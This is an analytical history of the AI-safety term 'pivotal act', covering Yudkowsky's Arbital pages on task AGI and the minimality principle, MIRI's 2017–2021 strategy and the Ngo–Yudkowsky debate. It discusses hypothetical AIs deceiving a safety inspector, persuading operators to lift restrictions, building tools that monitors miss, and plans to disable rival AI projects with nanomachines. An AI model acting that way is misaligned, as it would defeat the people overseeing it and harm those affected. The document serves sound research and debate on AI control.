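The wording was part of the trouble. One commenter observed that "pivotal act" sounds like something a journalist or a professor of literature might say, and that it practically invites exaggeration. The commenter suggested using a nonsense word such as "thinggummi" until everyone had agreed on a definition, then making a dull name out of that definition. Actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later might be called "gigayear benefit", a phrase few people would use to make a project sound exciting. The commenter did not propose renaming pivotal acts so late, but wanted future terms to be chosen more carefully.

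Someone else recommended acronyms, because nobody thinks they know what "CIA" means until they learn it, whereas everyone already uses the words "pivotal" and "act". Another participant disagreed because acronyms soon become hard to tell apart. Another commenter thought the whole effort was doomed because jargon always changes, and said writers should spend a few more words explaining what they mean each time they use it.

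A dull name like "gigayear benefit" would probably have reduced the temptation to boast. It would have done less to keep the meaning narrow, because it leaves out the requirement Yudkowsky most wanted to protect, that an act change the nature of the game. Without that requirement, a one-point improvement in humanity's odds could count, since its benefit could also last a billion years. Readers learn how strict the requirement is mainly from his examples. A new name would still have needed a page of examples, and Raemon's impression was that most people who used the old name had never read the page.

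## The search for the least dangerous pivotal act

A strict definition of a pivotal act also helps AI designers choose a task for an AI. On Arbital, Yudkowsky reduced the general problem of limited AI to finding a pivotal act such that an AI that did it, and not certain other things, would be much safer to build. Designers who choose the task first can then leave out any dangerous ability it doesn't require.

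### Kinds of advanced AI

The *Strategic AGI typology*, which Yudkowsky last edited on Arbital on 30 December 2015, is a short paragraph above a list of links. He sorted AIs into classes broad enough to match different strategic situations, and did not mean the list to be complete. Some classes overlap. The typology lists oracles and AIs built from known algorithms alongside task AGIs, but Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* treats both as types of task AGI. A third type is the behaviorist genie, the AI in Yudkowsky's example that uploads researchers without modelling minds in detail.

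| Type | What it could do | What its makers would need | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AGI | Pursue good outcomes indefinitely, without orders | A full and correct account of what is good, before they switch it on | It accepts no later correction |
| Task AGI | Finish one limited job at a time, perhaps a pivotal one | Ways to specify the job, limit side effects and stop the AI midway | It tempts its users for as long as they have it |
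| Behaviorist genie | Invent and deploy nanotechnology | Most of what a task AGI needs, and a way to detect when it starts to model a mind | It can't help with questions about minds, including much of alignment |
| Known-algorithm AI | Similar engineering, on a very large computer cluster | Strong enough algorithms without self-improvement, and constant monitoring | A rival that allows self-improvement may finish first |

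Arbital gives four reasons why a task AGI might be safer than an autonomous AGI. A task AGI can ask its user questions before and during a job. It needs only enough power for that job, whereas an autonomous AGI would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The job is finite, and the AGI's makers have to describe only that job, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, instead of everything that people value.

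Each advantage depends on further work. Asking questions helps only if the AI notices that an order is ambiguous, and a job ends only if the AI doesn't keep working to make the result slightly better or more certain. According to the page, a task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky still advised researchers to think about autonomous AGIs first, so that they would list all the problems before deciding which ones a task AGI avoids.

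In March 2016, MIRI was becoming more interested in sponsoring technical work on task AGIs. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) used a deliberately silly test job for such an AI, painting every car on Earth pink. The AI might paint everything pink to be sure of including every car. Or it might paint the cars white and light them with pink lamps, because white paint is cheaper. If it used nanomachines, an abort button would have to stop those too, since they would keep running if only the AI were switched off.

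The AI also has to learn what the job is. If a user holds a picture of a pink car in front of a webcam, the AI receives only a pattern of pixels, and might try to produce more pink pixels. Christiano commented that the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn had told him about a similar fault in a real robot. The robot held a block where it appeared on camera to be in a slot, when it was far away. Finn's team apparently solved the problem by giving the robot the positions of its joints. That fix was easy because the team could see where the block was, but people may not be able to tell what a much smarter AI has got wrong.

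Yudkowsky proposed several partial remedies:

- **Conservative concepts** include as few things as possible while staying simple. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" fits, but "odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more cautious. An AI that learned "burrito" in this way would make one much like those it had seen, and would be less likely to add poison.
- **Low impact** means avoiding all large side effects, in the hope that "large" is easier to define than "bad". A poor definition could lead the AI to freeze everything in place, or to alter people's brains so that they don't notice its work.
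- **Mild optimisation** means that the AI stops when it has done the job fairly well. Without it, a low-impact AI might go to extremes to reduce its impact further. An AI that merely accepts any good enough result is not a solution, because rewriting itself to pursue the best possible result may also be good enough.

### Two ways to leave abilities out

The behaviorist genie, an AI restricted from modelling minds, is named after psychologists who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. According to Arbital, the restriction reduces the risks of mindcrime and manipulation, and might also make self-improvement harder. An AI that understood only materials and technology could still perform some pivotal acts, so the behaviorist genie was one of the few open candidates for an AI both limited and useful enough.

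The hard part is telling when the AI is modelling a person. It might do so indirectly while modelling anything that people partly affect, including most things on the Earth's surface. Human monitors could approve each new subject, but Arbital warns of an AI that tries to open one every second. If each request took a minute to check, the project would need 180 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks to handle the 86,400 requests a day.

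Christiano thought the idea too improbable to work on before more urgent problems. He doubted that people would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also thought if an AI became dangerous whenever it began to think about people, something was deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble in another way. This is a good argument against relying on the restriction alone, but a weaker one against adding it as an extra precaution, since an AI with a hidden fault can do less harm if it is bad at deceiving people.

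According to Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a known-algorithm AI might get its advantage from the size of its computers, and its makers would watch everything it worked on. But nobody knew how much ability the makers would lose by not letting the AI improve itself, which is one reason MIRI did not study only this type.

Good intentions would not be enough to prevent self-improvement either. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they invented calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic differently. An AI that wanted to think differently might build tools outside itself, and its monitors might miss some of them.

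A commenter on the page saw no real difference between self-modification and using AI tools to design better AI. One person replied with the example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that improved itself to some extent but left every problem of control to Lenat. This person expected later systems to be equally lopsided, good at designing AI and no help in aligning it. The first commenter accepted that alignment might be harder to check than performance, but did not think this meant AI would help "not at all".

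The same reply assumed that people running known algorithms on a huge computer could also follow the AI's thoughts reasonably well. Knowing the algorithms doesn't guarantee this, because engineers can fully understand the procedure that trains a neural network and still not understand what the network has learned.

### The minimality principle

In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky gave a rule for choosing among possible plans. He last edited the page on 19 October 2017. Its premise is that the people who build the first sufficiently advanced AI will be in an extremely dangerous position, where a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous. From this he drew three instructions:

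- The first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing the AGIs that immediately follow it from destroying the world six months later.
- The least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AGI. It may not be the plan with the fewest physical steps that seem risky in the ordinary sense.
- If a kind of thought is dangerous but sometimes necessary, the AGI should have as few thoughts of that kind as possible.

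Yudkowsky's example of a dangerous thought is a search for ways to reach a goal using strategies from every field. Suppose a factory's AI has to increase output. If it searches only within engineering, it may redesign a machine, but a search across every field may reveal that deceiving the safety inspector is easier. Yudkowsky suggested keeping routine work within one field. Each wider search would need permission, and operators would check the results before the AI went any further.

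The principle favours not having a dangerous ability over having it and controlling it. Arbital's *Limited AGI* puts this as "don't run the search", rather than making sure the search returns the right answer. But general abilities are hard to separate. An AGI would not have separate hand-built modules for cars and planes, so its makers could not simply weaken the one for planes. More power also helps with almost any goal, so they would have to work in many places to remove the AI's reasons for seeking it.

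Suppose an AGI can stop rival projects either by persuading every major government to ban them or by designing molecular machines that disable the projects' computers. This is a constructed example, because Yudkowsky did not compare two complete plans on the page.

| | Persuading governments | Disabling computers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical steps | Letters, speeches and meetings | Releasing machines around the world to damage other people's property |
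| Thinking required | Detailed models of politicians and voters, and strategies from many fields | Mostly physics, chemistry and engineering, with very simple models of people |
| Typical disaster | The AI uses its skill at persuasion on its own operators | The machines spread too far or destroy hospital computers |
| Safer by ordinary standards? | Yes | No |
| Safer by the minimality principle? | No | Yes |

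An AI that can change the policy of every major government can probably also persuade its operators to remove its restrictions. The operators would have trouble noticing, because each step would look like ordinary conversation. The machines are more alarming, but outside engineers could examine their design before release.

Physical danger also matters. Suppose the persuasion plan has a 1% chance of a physical disaster and a 30% chance of one caused by the AI's thinking, while the engineering plan has a 10% chance of each. If the risks are independent, the persuasion plan avoids both disasters about 69% of the time and the engineering plan 81%. But if the engineering plan had more than a 23% chance of causing a physical disaster, the persuasion plan would be safer. Taken literally, the principle would favour the engineering plan in both cases, because it ranks plans only by the thinking they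 need. It works better as a warning that people tend to notice frightening machinery but overlook the dangers of an AI's thinking.

### A short lead and a slow project

Yudkowsky assumed a six-month lead without explaining the figure. A project with a ten-year lead could consider gentler plans, including ones that depend on treaties. With a lead of a few days, operators would have no time to check each dangerous search. The length of the lead also affects how good a particular act is. Yudkowsky's uploaded researchers would experience about 5,000 years in six months, but they would still have to finish in time to stop the next AGI.

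The principle also assumes that more capability means more danger. This is plausible for the ability to deceive people or acquire resources, but less clear for the ability to understand instructions. An AI that understands people poorly may not realise that it should ask a question. Leaving out an ability can make some accidents more likely while making a deliberate takeover harder.

A careful project also has to be the first to build AGI. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computers. One cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence with no limits. The other hurries where it can but is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success. He proposed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less.

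If the reckless project takes T years, the careful one takes at least T + min(T/2, 2) years. The careful project therefore needs a head start of at least min(T/2, 2) + 0.5 years to finish six months before a reckless rival.

| Reckless project | Careful project | Head start needed to finish six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | At least 1.5 years | At least 1 year |
| 2 years | At least 3 years | At least 1.5 years |
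| 4 years | At least 6 years | At least 2.5 years |
| 10 years | At least 12 years | At least 2.5 years |

Most of the evidence in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* comes from other kinds of engineering. NASA produced almost faultless code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons would work faster if they operated on large plants instead of people and were allowed to kill one in ten. These comparisons make it very likely that safety takes extra work, but a rich project could do some of its checking in parallel and finish sooner than its costs suggest.

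The stronger evidence is a list of specific delays that more money would not easily remove. People would have to approve every major step, so the AI could go no faster than they did. Its makers might stop it after each surprise until they understood what had happened. They might also refuse to rent computers from Amazon because they would not trust the company with their code. The list also includes limits on searches across fields, so following the minimality principle would slow the project too.

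### Who would act, and with what right

Arbital has little on how to avoid a race between projects. *AI arms races*, a stub last edited in May 2016, is a single sentence by Yudkowsky, who wrote that races are bad because they cause "competitive races to the bottom on safety". It covers neither who might race nor how anyone could stop them.

Yudkowsky and alexei's *Coordinative AI development hypothetical* (December 2015), another very short page, imagines an effective world government that monitors all computers, so that rogue AI projects are not a problem. It asks what the ideal course of research would be in that world but does not describe one. Yudkowsky and alexei thought the exercise would reveal which safety shortcuts people take only because they have rivals. Researchers could also stop reminding themselves "every 30 seconds" that there wouldn't be time, and might find a safe method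 that turned out to be quick.

In that world, the government would already have stopped reckless competitors, so the first AGI would not need to. Pivotal acts of this kind are therefore a substitute for cooperation. The hypothetical shows what people lose by not cooperating, but it is not a plan for getting them to cooperate.

A project that could stop every other project would have enormous power. In *Moral hazards in AGI development*, Yudkowsky was mainly concerned that its members might abuse that power, and he wanted to limit how long they faced the temptation. This was one reason to eventually hand control to an autonomous AGI, though not at the first attempt. The AGI's goal might be "coherent extrapolated volition", which Arbital explains as what humans would want if they knew what the AI knew, thought as fast as it did, and understood themselves.

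Yudkowsky did not think outside supervision would solve the problem, because supervisors can abuse power too. He recommended that the AI carry out a task only if both the programmers and their overseers agree, which gives each group a veto. Both vetoes also have to work in practice. If the overseers could take a month to build a version of the AI that obeyed only them, the programmers' veto would give them little protection.

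Suppose each of the two groups has an independent 10% chance of wanting to misuse the AI. The chance of misuse is 19% if either can act alone and 1% if both must agree. But if each group also has a 10% chance of rejecting a good task, requiring both to agree blocks that task 19% of the time. If there are only six months to prevent a disaster, wrongly refusing a task could do as much harm as approving a bad one.

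This arrangement protects against corruption but does not give anyone the right to act for the whole world. The programmers and overseers could agree, have excellent motives, and still impose their decision on billions of people who had no say in it. In the page's two paragraphs, Yudkowsky did not discuss what would make that legitimate.

### How much alignment the plan postpones

An AI that can stop all dangerous AI projects must already be very powerful. If its makers can trust it with that job, they seem to have solved most of the alignment problem that the plan was supposed to postpone. The Arbital pages concede much of this, saying that even a behaviorist genie would need solutions to most of the problems of building a genie and keeping it open to correction.

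Yudkowsky answered that the AI's makers could postpone describing everything people value. In a discussion with Christiano on Arbital, he gave the example of a cautious AI that makes a burrito. The AI needs to avoid needless side effects and report any large effects it expects so that people can check them, but it does not need to know whether making burritos is good for society in the long run.

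He thought it more than 50% likely that an autonomous AGI is much harder to build, "and know that you've built", than a task AGI. But he allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in making an AI do anything its makers specify and keeping its goals stable. In that case, an autonomous AGI might be only 1% harder. The objection would then be right, and people would be accepting the temptations of a task AGI for almost no gain in safety.

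Christiano had a different objection to the plan. He thought that asking people for every important instruction would put the AI at a great disadvantage, especially if those people needed help from other AIs to decide, and those AIs had to ask people too. He proposed an AI that usually predicts what its user would say and only occasionally asks. He argued that if the original AI was safe and the predictions were good, the new one should be safe too, and that its mistakes would mostly be harmless because even a fairly poor predictor would not expect users to order their own deaths.

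Yudkowsky was less confident about the predictions. He imagined an important remark that a user makes in about one of every 100 rounds of instructions. An AI that always predicts the most likely response would never include it. If each round has an independent 1% chance of including the remark, a real user has about a 63% chance of making it at least once in 100 rounds. An AI could avoid this mistake by choosing responses in proportion to their probability, but it would still have to assign the remark some probability.

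Yudkowsky suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how many small faults an advanced AI could have without killing everyone. He compared building such an AI to building a space shuttle, which one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy. Christiano agreed that they differed on the chance of disaster, but thought most of their practical disagreements came from different approaches to research. He wanted to turn most of the problems on Yudkowsky's list into problems that an AI could learn to solve from human judgements. Yudkowsky expected some of them to need separate solutions before anyone could trust an AI with a pivotal act.

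## How MIRI's strategy used the idea, 2017 to 2021

In 2017 MIRI began to explain publicly how it thought humanity might survive the arrival of AGI. Its account closely follows Yudkowsky's Arbital pages. In both, somebody uses a limited AI to remove the immediate danger, and people settle the long-term future later, without hurry. But MIRI replaced most of the vocabulary, and the word "pivotal" does not appear in the fullest version of its account.

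### The change of plan in 2017

In September 2016, MIRI (2016) still placed its hopes in a whole research field. In its more optimistic scenarios, a research community would soon form, work out what the problems were and produce formal tools, and AI researchers in general would move towards "a minimal consensus about best practices". MIRI thought the future of AI was so uncertain that it mostly chose work likely to be useful in many different scenarios.

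By the spring of 2017, MIRI's senior staff had moderately raised their estimates of the chance that AGI would arrive early, though *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) still gave a medium-to-high probability to scenarios in which nobody had built AGI by 2035. One reason for the change was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Within months it went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best, and DeepMind did not need a major new idea to achieve this.

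This changed whom MIRI wanted to reach. If AGI is near, few important new developers will appear before it arrives, and the existing ones will have more influence over the outcome. MIRI therefore directed its outreach at OpenAI, DeepMind, other safety researchers and large funders. It also promised to write about practical guidelines for AGI projects and "task-directed AGI", a term Arbital also used.

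### A good future, traced backwards

MIRI published its plan on 1 December 2017 in *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, the post for a campaign that raised $2.5 million from 358 donors. MIRI's method was to start from a desired outcome, identify the most likely way it could come about, and repeat that step until it reached something people could do today.

| Step | What it involves | Nearest idea on Arbital |
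|---|---|---|
| 1. Good long-run outcomes | Humanity works out the best future it can and brings it about | A "win" |
| 2. A stable period | People have time to gain the knowledge and judgement they need | The "path to victory" |
| 3. An end to the acute risk period | AGI no longer threatens to cause a catastrophe within decades | What a pivotal act achieves |
| 4. A risk-mitigating technology | Somebody has the means to end the danger | Nanotechnology with a "direct route" to a good event |
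| 5. Task-directed AGI | An AI automates a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks | The same term |
| 6. Minimal aligned AGI | The AI has only the capabilities it needs for those tasks | Limited AI and the minimality principle |
| 7a. An operationally adequate project | A careful developer has a large enough lead to spend time on safety | None |
| 7b. White-boxed understanding | The developers know how each part of the system solves its problems | Partly, the known-algorithm AI |
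| 8. Alignment-conducive approaches | Leading researchers choose designs that are easy to understand and align | None |

MIRI put the stable period before the good future because it expected people under severe time pressure to make terrible permanent decisions. It listed solving alignment for "fully autonomous AGI systems", another Arbital term, among the things people might do once they had time.

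MIRI's new phrases differ slightly from the ones they replaced. "An end to the acute risk period" describes a result, while "pivotal act" draws attention to whoever brings it about. The new phrase is also narrower than the original "pivotal event", because step 3 requires the danger itself to end. A pivotal event could be a disaster, or the uploading of fifty researchers while their rivals carried on working.

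MIRI did not explain the change of wording, so any explanation is a guess. Donors who had never read Arbital would have found the plain phrases easier to follow, which may be enough to explain the change. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later described some of the topics as "reasonably sensitive", so MIRI may also have wanted to avoid dwelling on what one project might do to all the others.

In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Bensinger reported that at least two readers had misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned" AGI, as if developers should do as little alignment work as they could and then switch the system on. MIRI meant that developers should work as hard as possible on alignment and also give the system no more ability than it needed. A good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the AI turned out much smarter than its makers intended.

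One reader asked about a system whose makers knew it would become unsafe at some level of intelligence and kept it well below that level. Bensinger thought a project that relied heavily on this limit for its first AGI was probably in a very bad position. He preferred a system that would not look for solutions to problems its makers didn't want solved to one that looked for them and failed for lack of hardware.

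Issa Rice, who keeps a wiki on AI safety, asked how a minimal aligned AGI differed from a task AGI. MIRI had once wanted to build a fully autonomous AGI directly, but later planned to build a task AGI first. Rice wondered whether there were now three stages, with a minimal AGI building the task AGI. Steps 5 and 6 are most naturally read as describing the same machine, with step 5 covering its use and step 6 the need to build it. Bensinger's 2022 summary supports this reading, since it describes steps 3 to 6 as using "limited task AGI" to stop humanity from killing itself.

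### The likeliest route and the best one

At least two other readers thought the eight steps were MIRI's own programme. In *Two clarifications*, Bensinger explained that the steps were what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world, conditional on good outcomes". MIRI worked on step 8 and was not trying to build an AGI.

The condition makes the chain easy to misread as a guide to action, because the most common route to success need not be the one most likely to succeed. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 possible futures. In 80 of them people rely on a careful AGI project, and 8 of those end well. In the other 20 they rely on an international agreement, and 5 of those end well. The AGI project accounts for about 62% of the 13 good futures, but it succeeds only 10% of the time, compared with 25% for the agreement.

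Choosing the most likely answer at every step also leaves out more futures than it seems to. The chain has seven links from the good future back to step 8. If each link holds in 90% of the good futures that fit the chain so far, the full chain describes only 48% of good futures. If each holds in 80%, it describes 21%. MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that other paths were less probable but still deserved some of the world's resources, though it did not list them. Rice guessed that whole brain emulation and human enhancement were among the technologies MIRI had in mind for step 4, and both are on Yudkowsky's original list of pivotal events.

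The idea that people choose better when they are not about to die is hard to dispute. Step 4 is much more contestable, because MIRI expected that ending the danger would require a new technology, so politics alone would not be enough. Step 5 is the further claim that AGI will arrive before any other technology that could end the danger. Someone who rejects either claim can accept all the steps before it and still spend their career on something quite different.

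The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy later questioned whether limited tasks are easier to align. A common test case is an AI that puts a strawberry on a plate without harmful side effects. Kosoy argued that what an agent wants may have a fairly short mathematical definition, while "undesirable side effects" is much more complex than it sounds. If so, it might be easier to build an AI that works out what people want, and steps 5 and 6 would be unnecessary. Yudkowsky (2022), replying under *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, pointed out that people can be fooled about what they want, and that an AI would have to learn their preferences at safe levels of intelligence and apply them at dangerous ones. He thought this was far harder than training an AI to accept correction.

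### The kind of project that could be trusted

Step 7a carries much of the weight, because the plan puts an extremely powerful machine in the hands of one project. MIRI required the project to have:

- strong operational security, so that nobody steals its work;
- "research closure", the ability to keep its discoveries private;
- trustworthy command;
- a commitment to the common good;
- a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail;
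- enough resources;
- a heavy emphasis on alignment.

It did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions.

Bensinger explained the two vaguest terms. Trustworthy command means that everyone in charge understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that managers without technical training cannot interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. Commitment to the common good covers people alive today as well as the distant future, and includes enough moral humility not to rush into every idea that sounds good.

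The rule about deleting code protects people who want to stop, but it gives no one a way to restrain technical leaders who want to go ahead when they shouldn't. The demand for secrecy makes this worse, since outsiders would have to take the project's good intentions largely on trust. MIRI could reply that open publication would give the same machine to less careful people. That justifies keeping designs secret, but outside inspectors could still check who gives the orders.

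Yudkowsky wrote a longer paper on these standards in 2017, but MIRI staff repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with. On 30 May 2022 Bensinger published a lightly edited draft as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, with reminders throughout that it dated from 2017. He explained that MIRI had become less sure how best to secure a good future and now valued candid public discussion more. Until then, for about four and a half years, outsiders had the list of standards but little of the reasoning behind it.

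### What the plan favoured

*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) described MIRI's work on step 8 as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Nate Soares gave the example of infinity, which confused him at ten as much as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because later mathematicians had supplied better concepts. He wanted similar progress on ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming".

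Part of the new work was a search for foundations for AI other than gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small corrections. Soares hoped that MIRI's research might eventually make it possible to solve all the basic alignment problems. MIRI was still aiming for a task AGI, and a footnote limits these problems to the ones that must be solved for an AI to do limited tasks, leaving out some that must be solved for a fully autonomous AGI.

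He had little hope for efforts to make existing systems more robust. He thought an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align, even after great progress on robustness. MIRI therefore preferred work that would still be useful if alignment proved very hard. Bensinger stated this preference openly in 2022, when he asked for research that was unlikely to succeed but would help a great deal if it did, and contrasted it with work that was more likely to succeed but relied on optimistic assumptions.

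This is close to the reasoning behind pivotal acts, which also starts from what happens if a plan succeeds. Both have the same weakness, which is that it is hard to tell when a long shot is failing. Soares admitted that outsiders would have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them. By 2022, according to Bensinger, Soares and Yudkowsky felt that their past alignment research had failed. Some of it had produced results, but too slowly for the time they thought was left. Their disappointment counts against the particular research they chose, but it does not show that robustness work would have done better.

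The preference for a few careful projects also affected publication. From 2018, MIRI kept most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares thought a discovery like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, would be safe to share, while one like probability theory, which helped researchers invent modern machine learning, might speed up dangerous AI. He could not tell in advance which kind MIRI would make. He was in no hurry to promote the work until it was much clearer, or until a project with a commitment to the common good and an adequate security mindset approached MIRI.

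Soares wrote that public outreach could be hugely beneficial, but that most people worried about AGI were already doing it and MIRI was better at research. He also recommended the Governance of AI Program at the Future of Humanity Institute to readers interested in coordination between AI developers. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, observed that MIRI mostly left politics to others.

The claim that the framework itself made policy a lower priority is therefore an inference from the chain, which has no step for a law or a treaty. A government could be the AGI's builder in this chain, since MIRI thought the developer might be anything from a small startup to a multinational collaboration. But the chain also supports an argument for policy that MIRI did not develop. On Yudkowsky's estimates, the careful project might need a head start of two and a half years to finish six months before a reckless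 rival. A regulation that slowed reckless developers by two years would provide most of that head start, though it would not end the acute risk period by itself.

### A word that few people knew

In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon recalled hearing people discuss the term "pivotal act" only from 2020 on, and said it spread quickly once MIRI released its 2021 conversations. This is one person's memory, but it fits with the fundraising post, which doesn't use the word.

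LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* tag gives weaker support. The earliest of the posts visible near the top of its list is the first of those conversations, from 15 November 2021. Readers add tags by hand, often years later, so they could easily have missed older discussions.

### Ngo's doubts

The conversations took place on the chat service Discord, and MIRI published them almost uncut. In the first, from September 2021, Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, while Soares moderated. Yudkowsky asked readers not to sum up any of his replies as his "main" argument, because he was answering one person's doubts.

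In the transcript on the EA Forum, he expected that, even in the best case, the period when only a few groups had AGI would last between three months and two years. After that, too many people would be able to destroy the world by turning up a system's intelligence. He thought one of the first groups therefore had to use its AGI to prevent this, choosing the least dangerous act that would work. His usual example was releasing tiny self-copying machines that would destroy the world's AI chips and do nothing else.

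He did not intend to do this, because the machines would have to work safely all over the world, which would require far too much alignment. He used the example to show how powerful an act had to be, and how far it had to go beyond anything politicians would accept. He had an easier act in mind but considered it just as unacceptable and did not name it. His claim is therefore difficult to test, since the example shows what sort of act might be sufficient but nobody else can judge whether the unnamed one is easy enough.

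Ngo proposed having the AI make progress on alignment faster than people could. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than having it design machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He expected any workable solution to be 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need, and 2% letting it think about a dangerous subject while asking it not to find a strategy that killed everyone.

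Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how closely abilities are connected. Ngo thought an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be bad at pursuing goals in it, especially if nobody had trained it to act over weeks or months. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He said its makers could train it to refuse blue cars, but it would still have the skill to drive them. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together, and Yudkowsky accepted that this error exists too.

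The AI models that proved famous theorems in 2026 are some evidence for both Ngo's and Yudkowsky's views. They reached superhuman results in mathematics before any AI had taken over the world, which Ngo expected to be possible. But the same models write software and scientific papers, so several of the abilities did arrive together. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that theorem proving might be one of the safer skills.

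Ngo also doubted the question itself, saying that the "pivotal act" framing "builds in doom by default". The original definition doesn't assume doom, since an event could be pivotal in a world that was likely to survive. Yudkowsky added that assumption when he argued that the world would be destroyed unless someone acted within two years. People who share it may prefer a risky act to none, but those who think the world will probably survive without one could see the same act as the greatest danger it faces.

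Ngo offered no rival plan. He called his intuitions about pivotal acts "not very specific" and was uncertain about the politics. He expected early AGIs to create great wealth and many scientific advances, after which people would take the danger much more seriously. Yudkowsky said he could easily build a safe rock if a rock were enough to save the world, and he kept asking what anyone would do with the weakened, safer AI.

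In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether governments could control AGI as they have controlled nuclear weapons. Ngo pointed out that somebody in the 1930s would have found the actual history of these weapons absurdly optimistic. Arms control became easier to plan once people knew how to enrich uranium, and he hoped that details about AI, such as its need for computing power, would be equally useful. Yudkowsky agreed that a narrow supply chain for chips might help. But he did not think complicated things were generally easier to control, and he named three ways in which AGI is worse than a bomb:

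- A more powerful AGI earns more money, so its owners always have a reason to go further.
- Better software can replace hardware, which is much easier to count.
- Nobody knows at what point the system becomes deadly.

Ngo cited an OpenAI measurement that quantifies the second problem. Over seven years, better methods had made AI training 44 times as efficient, so the computing power needed for the same result halved about every 15 months. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 44,000 chips today and governments forbid anyone to own more than 10,000. After seven years at that rate, it would need only 1,000. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and a completely new method could suddenly make it ineffective. Yudkowsky granted that great powers might hold out for those seven years if AGI had no hidden danger point and its owners were not tempted to push it further.

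Carl Shulman, another participant, contrasted the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspections and failed, with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which had inspections and worked. The biological weapons treaty lacked inspections because the great powers cared little about those weapons. Shulman imagined governments signing pleasant principles on AI safety and then building AGI dangerously anyway, which Yudkowsky found "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE". The comparison still leaves Ngo some hope, since it suggests that treaties can work when governments are frightened enough to check on one another.

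Soares concluded that one of the two big disagreements was how easily people could end the acute risk period with politics or with AI too weak to be frightening. This disagreement was about step 4 of the 2017 chain, where MIRI had assumed that only a new technology could end the period. Ngo said his next task was probably to come up with concrete governance plans he was excited about, and that this would take him a long time.

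Many readers first met the term in these transcripts and had to work out its meaning from context. The entry on pivotal acts in Rice's wiki, which takes its examples from the first conversation, begins "putting down my guess here". In it, Rice asks whether a pivotal act has to be good or could also include destroying the world. Rice had studied MIRI's strategy closely enough to question its staff about individual phrases, and still could not tell. The question was fair, because the answer had just changed. On 16 November 2021, the day after the first transcript appeared, a commenter reported in *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* that he had edited the Arbital definition to match common usage.

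## The 2021 rewriting and the dispute of 2022

The commenter who edited the definition on 16 November 2021, apparently Rob Bensinger of MIRI, checked with Yudkowsky first. He limited "pivotal" to good events because he thought it confusing to use one word for both saving the world and destroying it. Within seven months, critics were attacking the term for a different reason. They took a pivotal act to mean one AI project forcibly shutting down all the others, which the new definition does not require.

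### What readers thought would count

The edit came out of a thread about whether launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth would be pivotal. One reader thought it would not be, because the danger would return once people rebuilt the factories, within a generation, or better algorithms let older chips run an AGI. A second reader replied that the strike would be pivotal if AI were about to kill everyone within six months to two years, because a ten-year delay would give alignment research five to twenty times as much time.

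Somebody else gave an example that would count: tiny machines that melt every large collection of AI chips and then stop anyone from building a new one. This would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to resume it, whereas the nuclear strike only causes a delay that ends by itself. Readers objected to this example too, because ordinary processors can do much of the work of AI chips, and designers could find out how the machines identified AI chips and disguise their products. The reply was that anyone able to release such machines could also respond to these tricks.

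One reader of the new definition judged the nuclear strike borderline and concluded that every good outcome on the list depended on solving alignment. That objection is fair for the entries that need a task AGI, but wrong about strong human enhancement, which people might achieve without any AI.

### Bensinger's reasons and the new terms

Bensinger's main reason for the change was that destroying the world seemed "drastically easier" to him than saving it. Under the old definition, the easiest pivotal event might be building a misaligned AI. Including such events doesn't help a company work out how to end the danger, and it makes pivotal events look much easier than the useful ones are.

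Bensinger had also noticed that people who used the word were nearly always asking about good acts, and he knew of no short, clear synonym for "good pivotal act". Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement", but few people used it, and it still contained the word "pivotal", which was also applied to disasters. Bensinger rarely needed a term that covered both good and bad events. He did want one for AI capable of causing either, but "AGI" or "advanced agent" was enough.

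| Meaning | Before the edit | Since the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Any event, good or bad, that makes a large difference a billion years later | Pivotal event | Astronomically significant event, or "a-event" |
| The good kind | Pivotal achievement, or "pivotal" with a word like "positive" | Pivotal act, pivotal achievement or astronomical achievement |
| The bad kind | Pivotal catastrophe | Existential catastrophe, or "x-catastrophe" |

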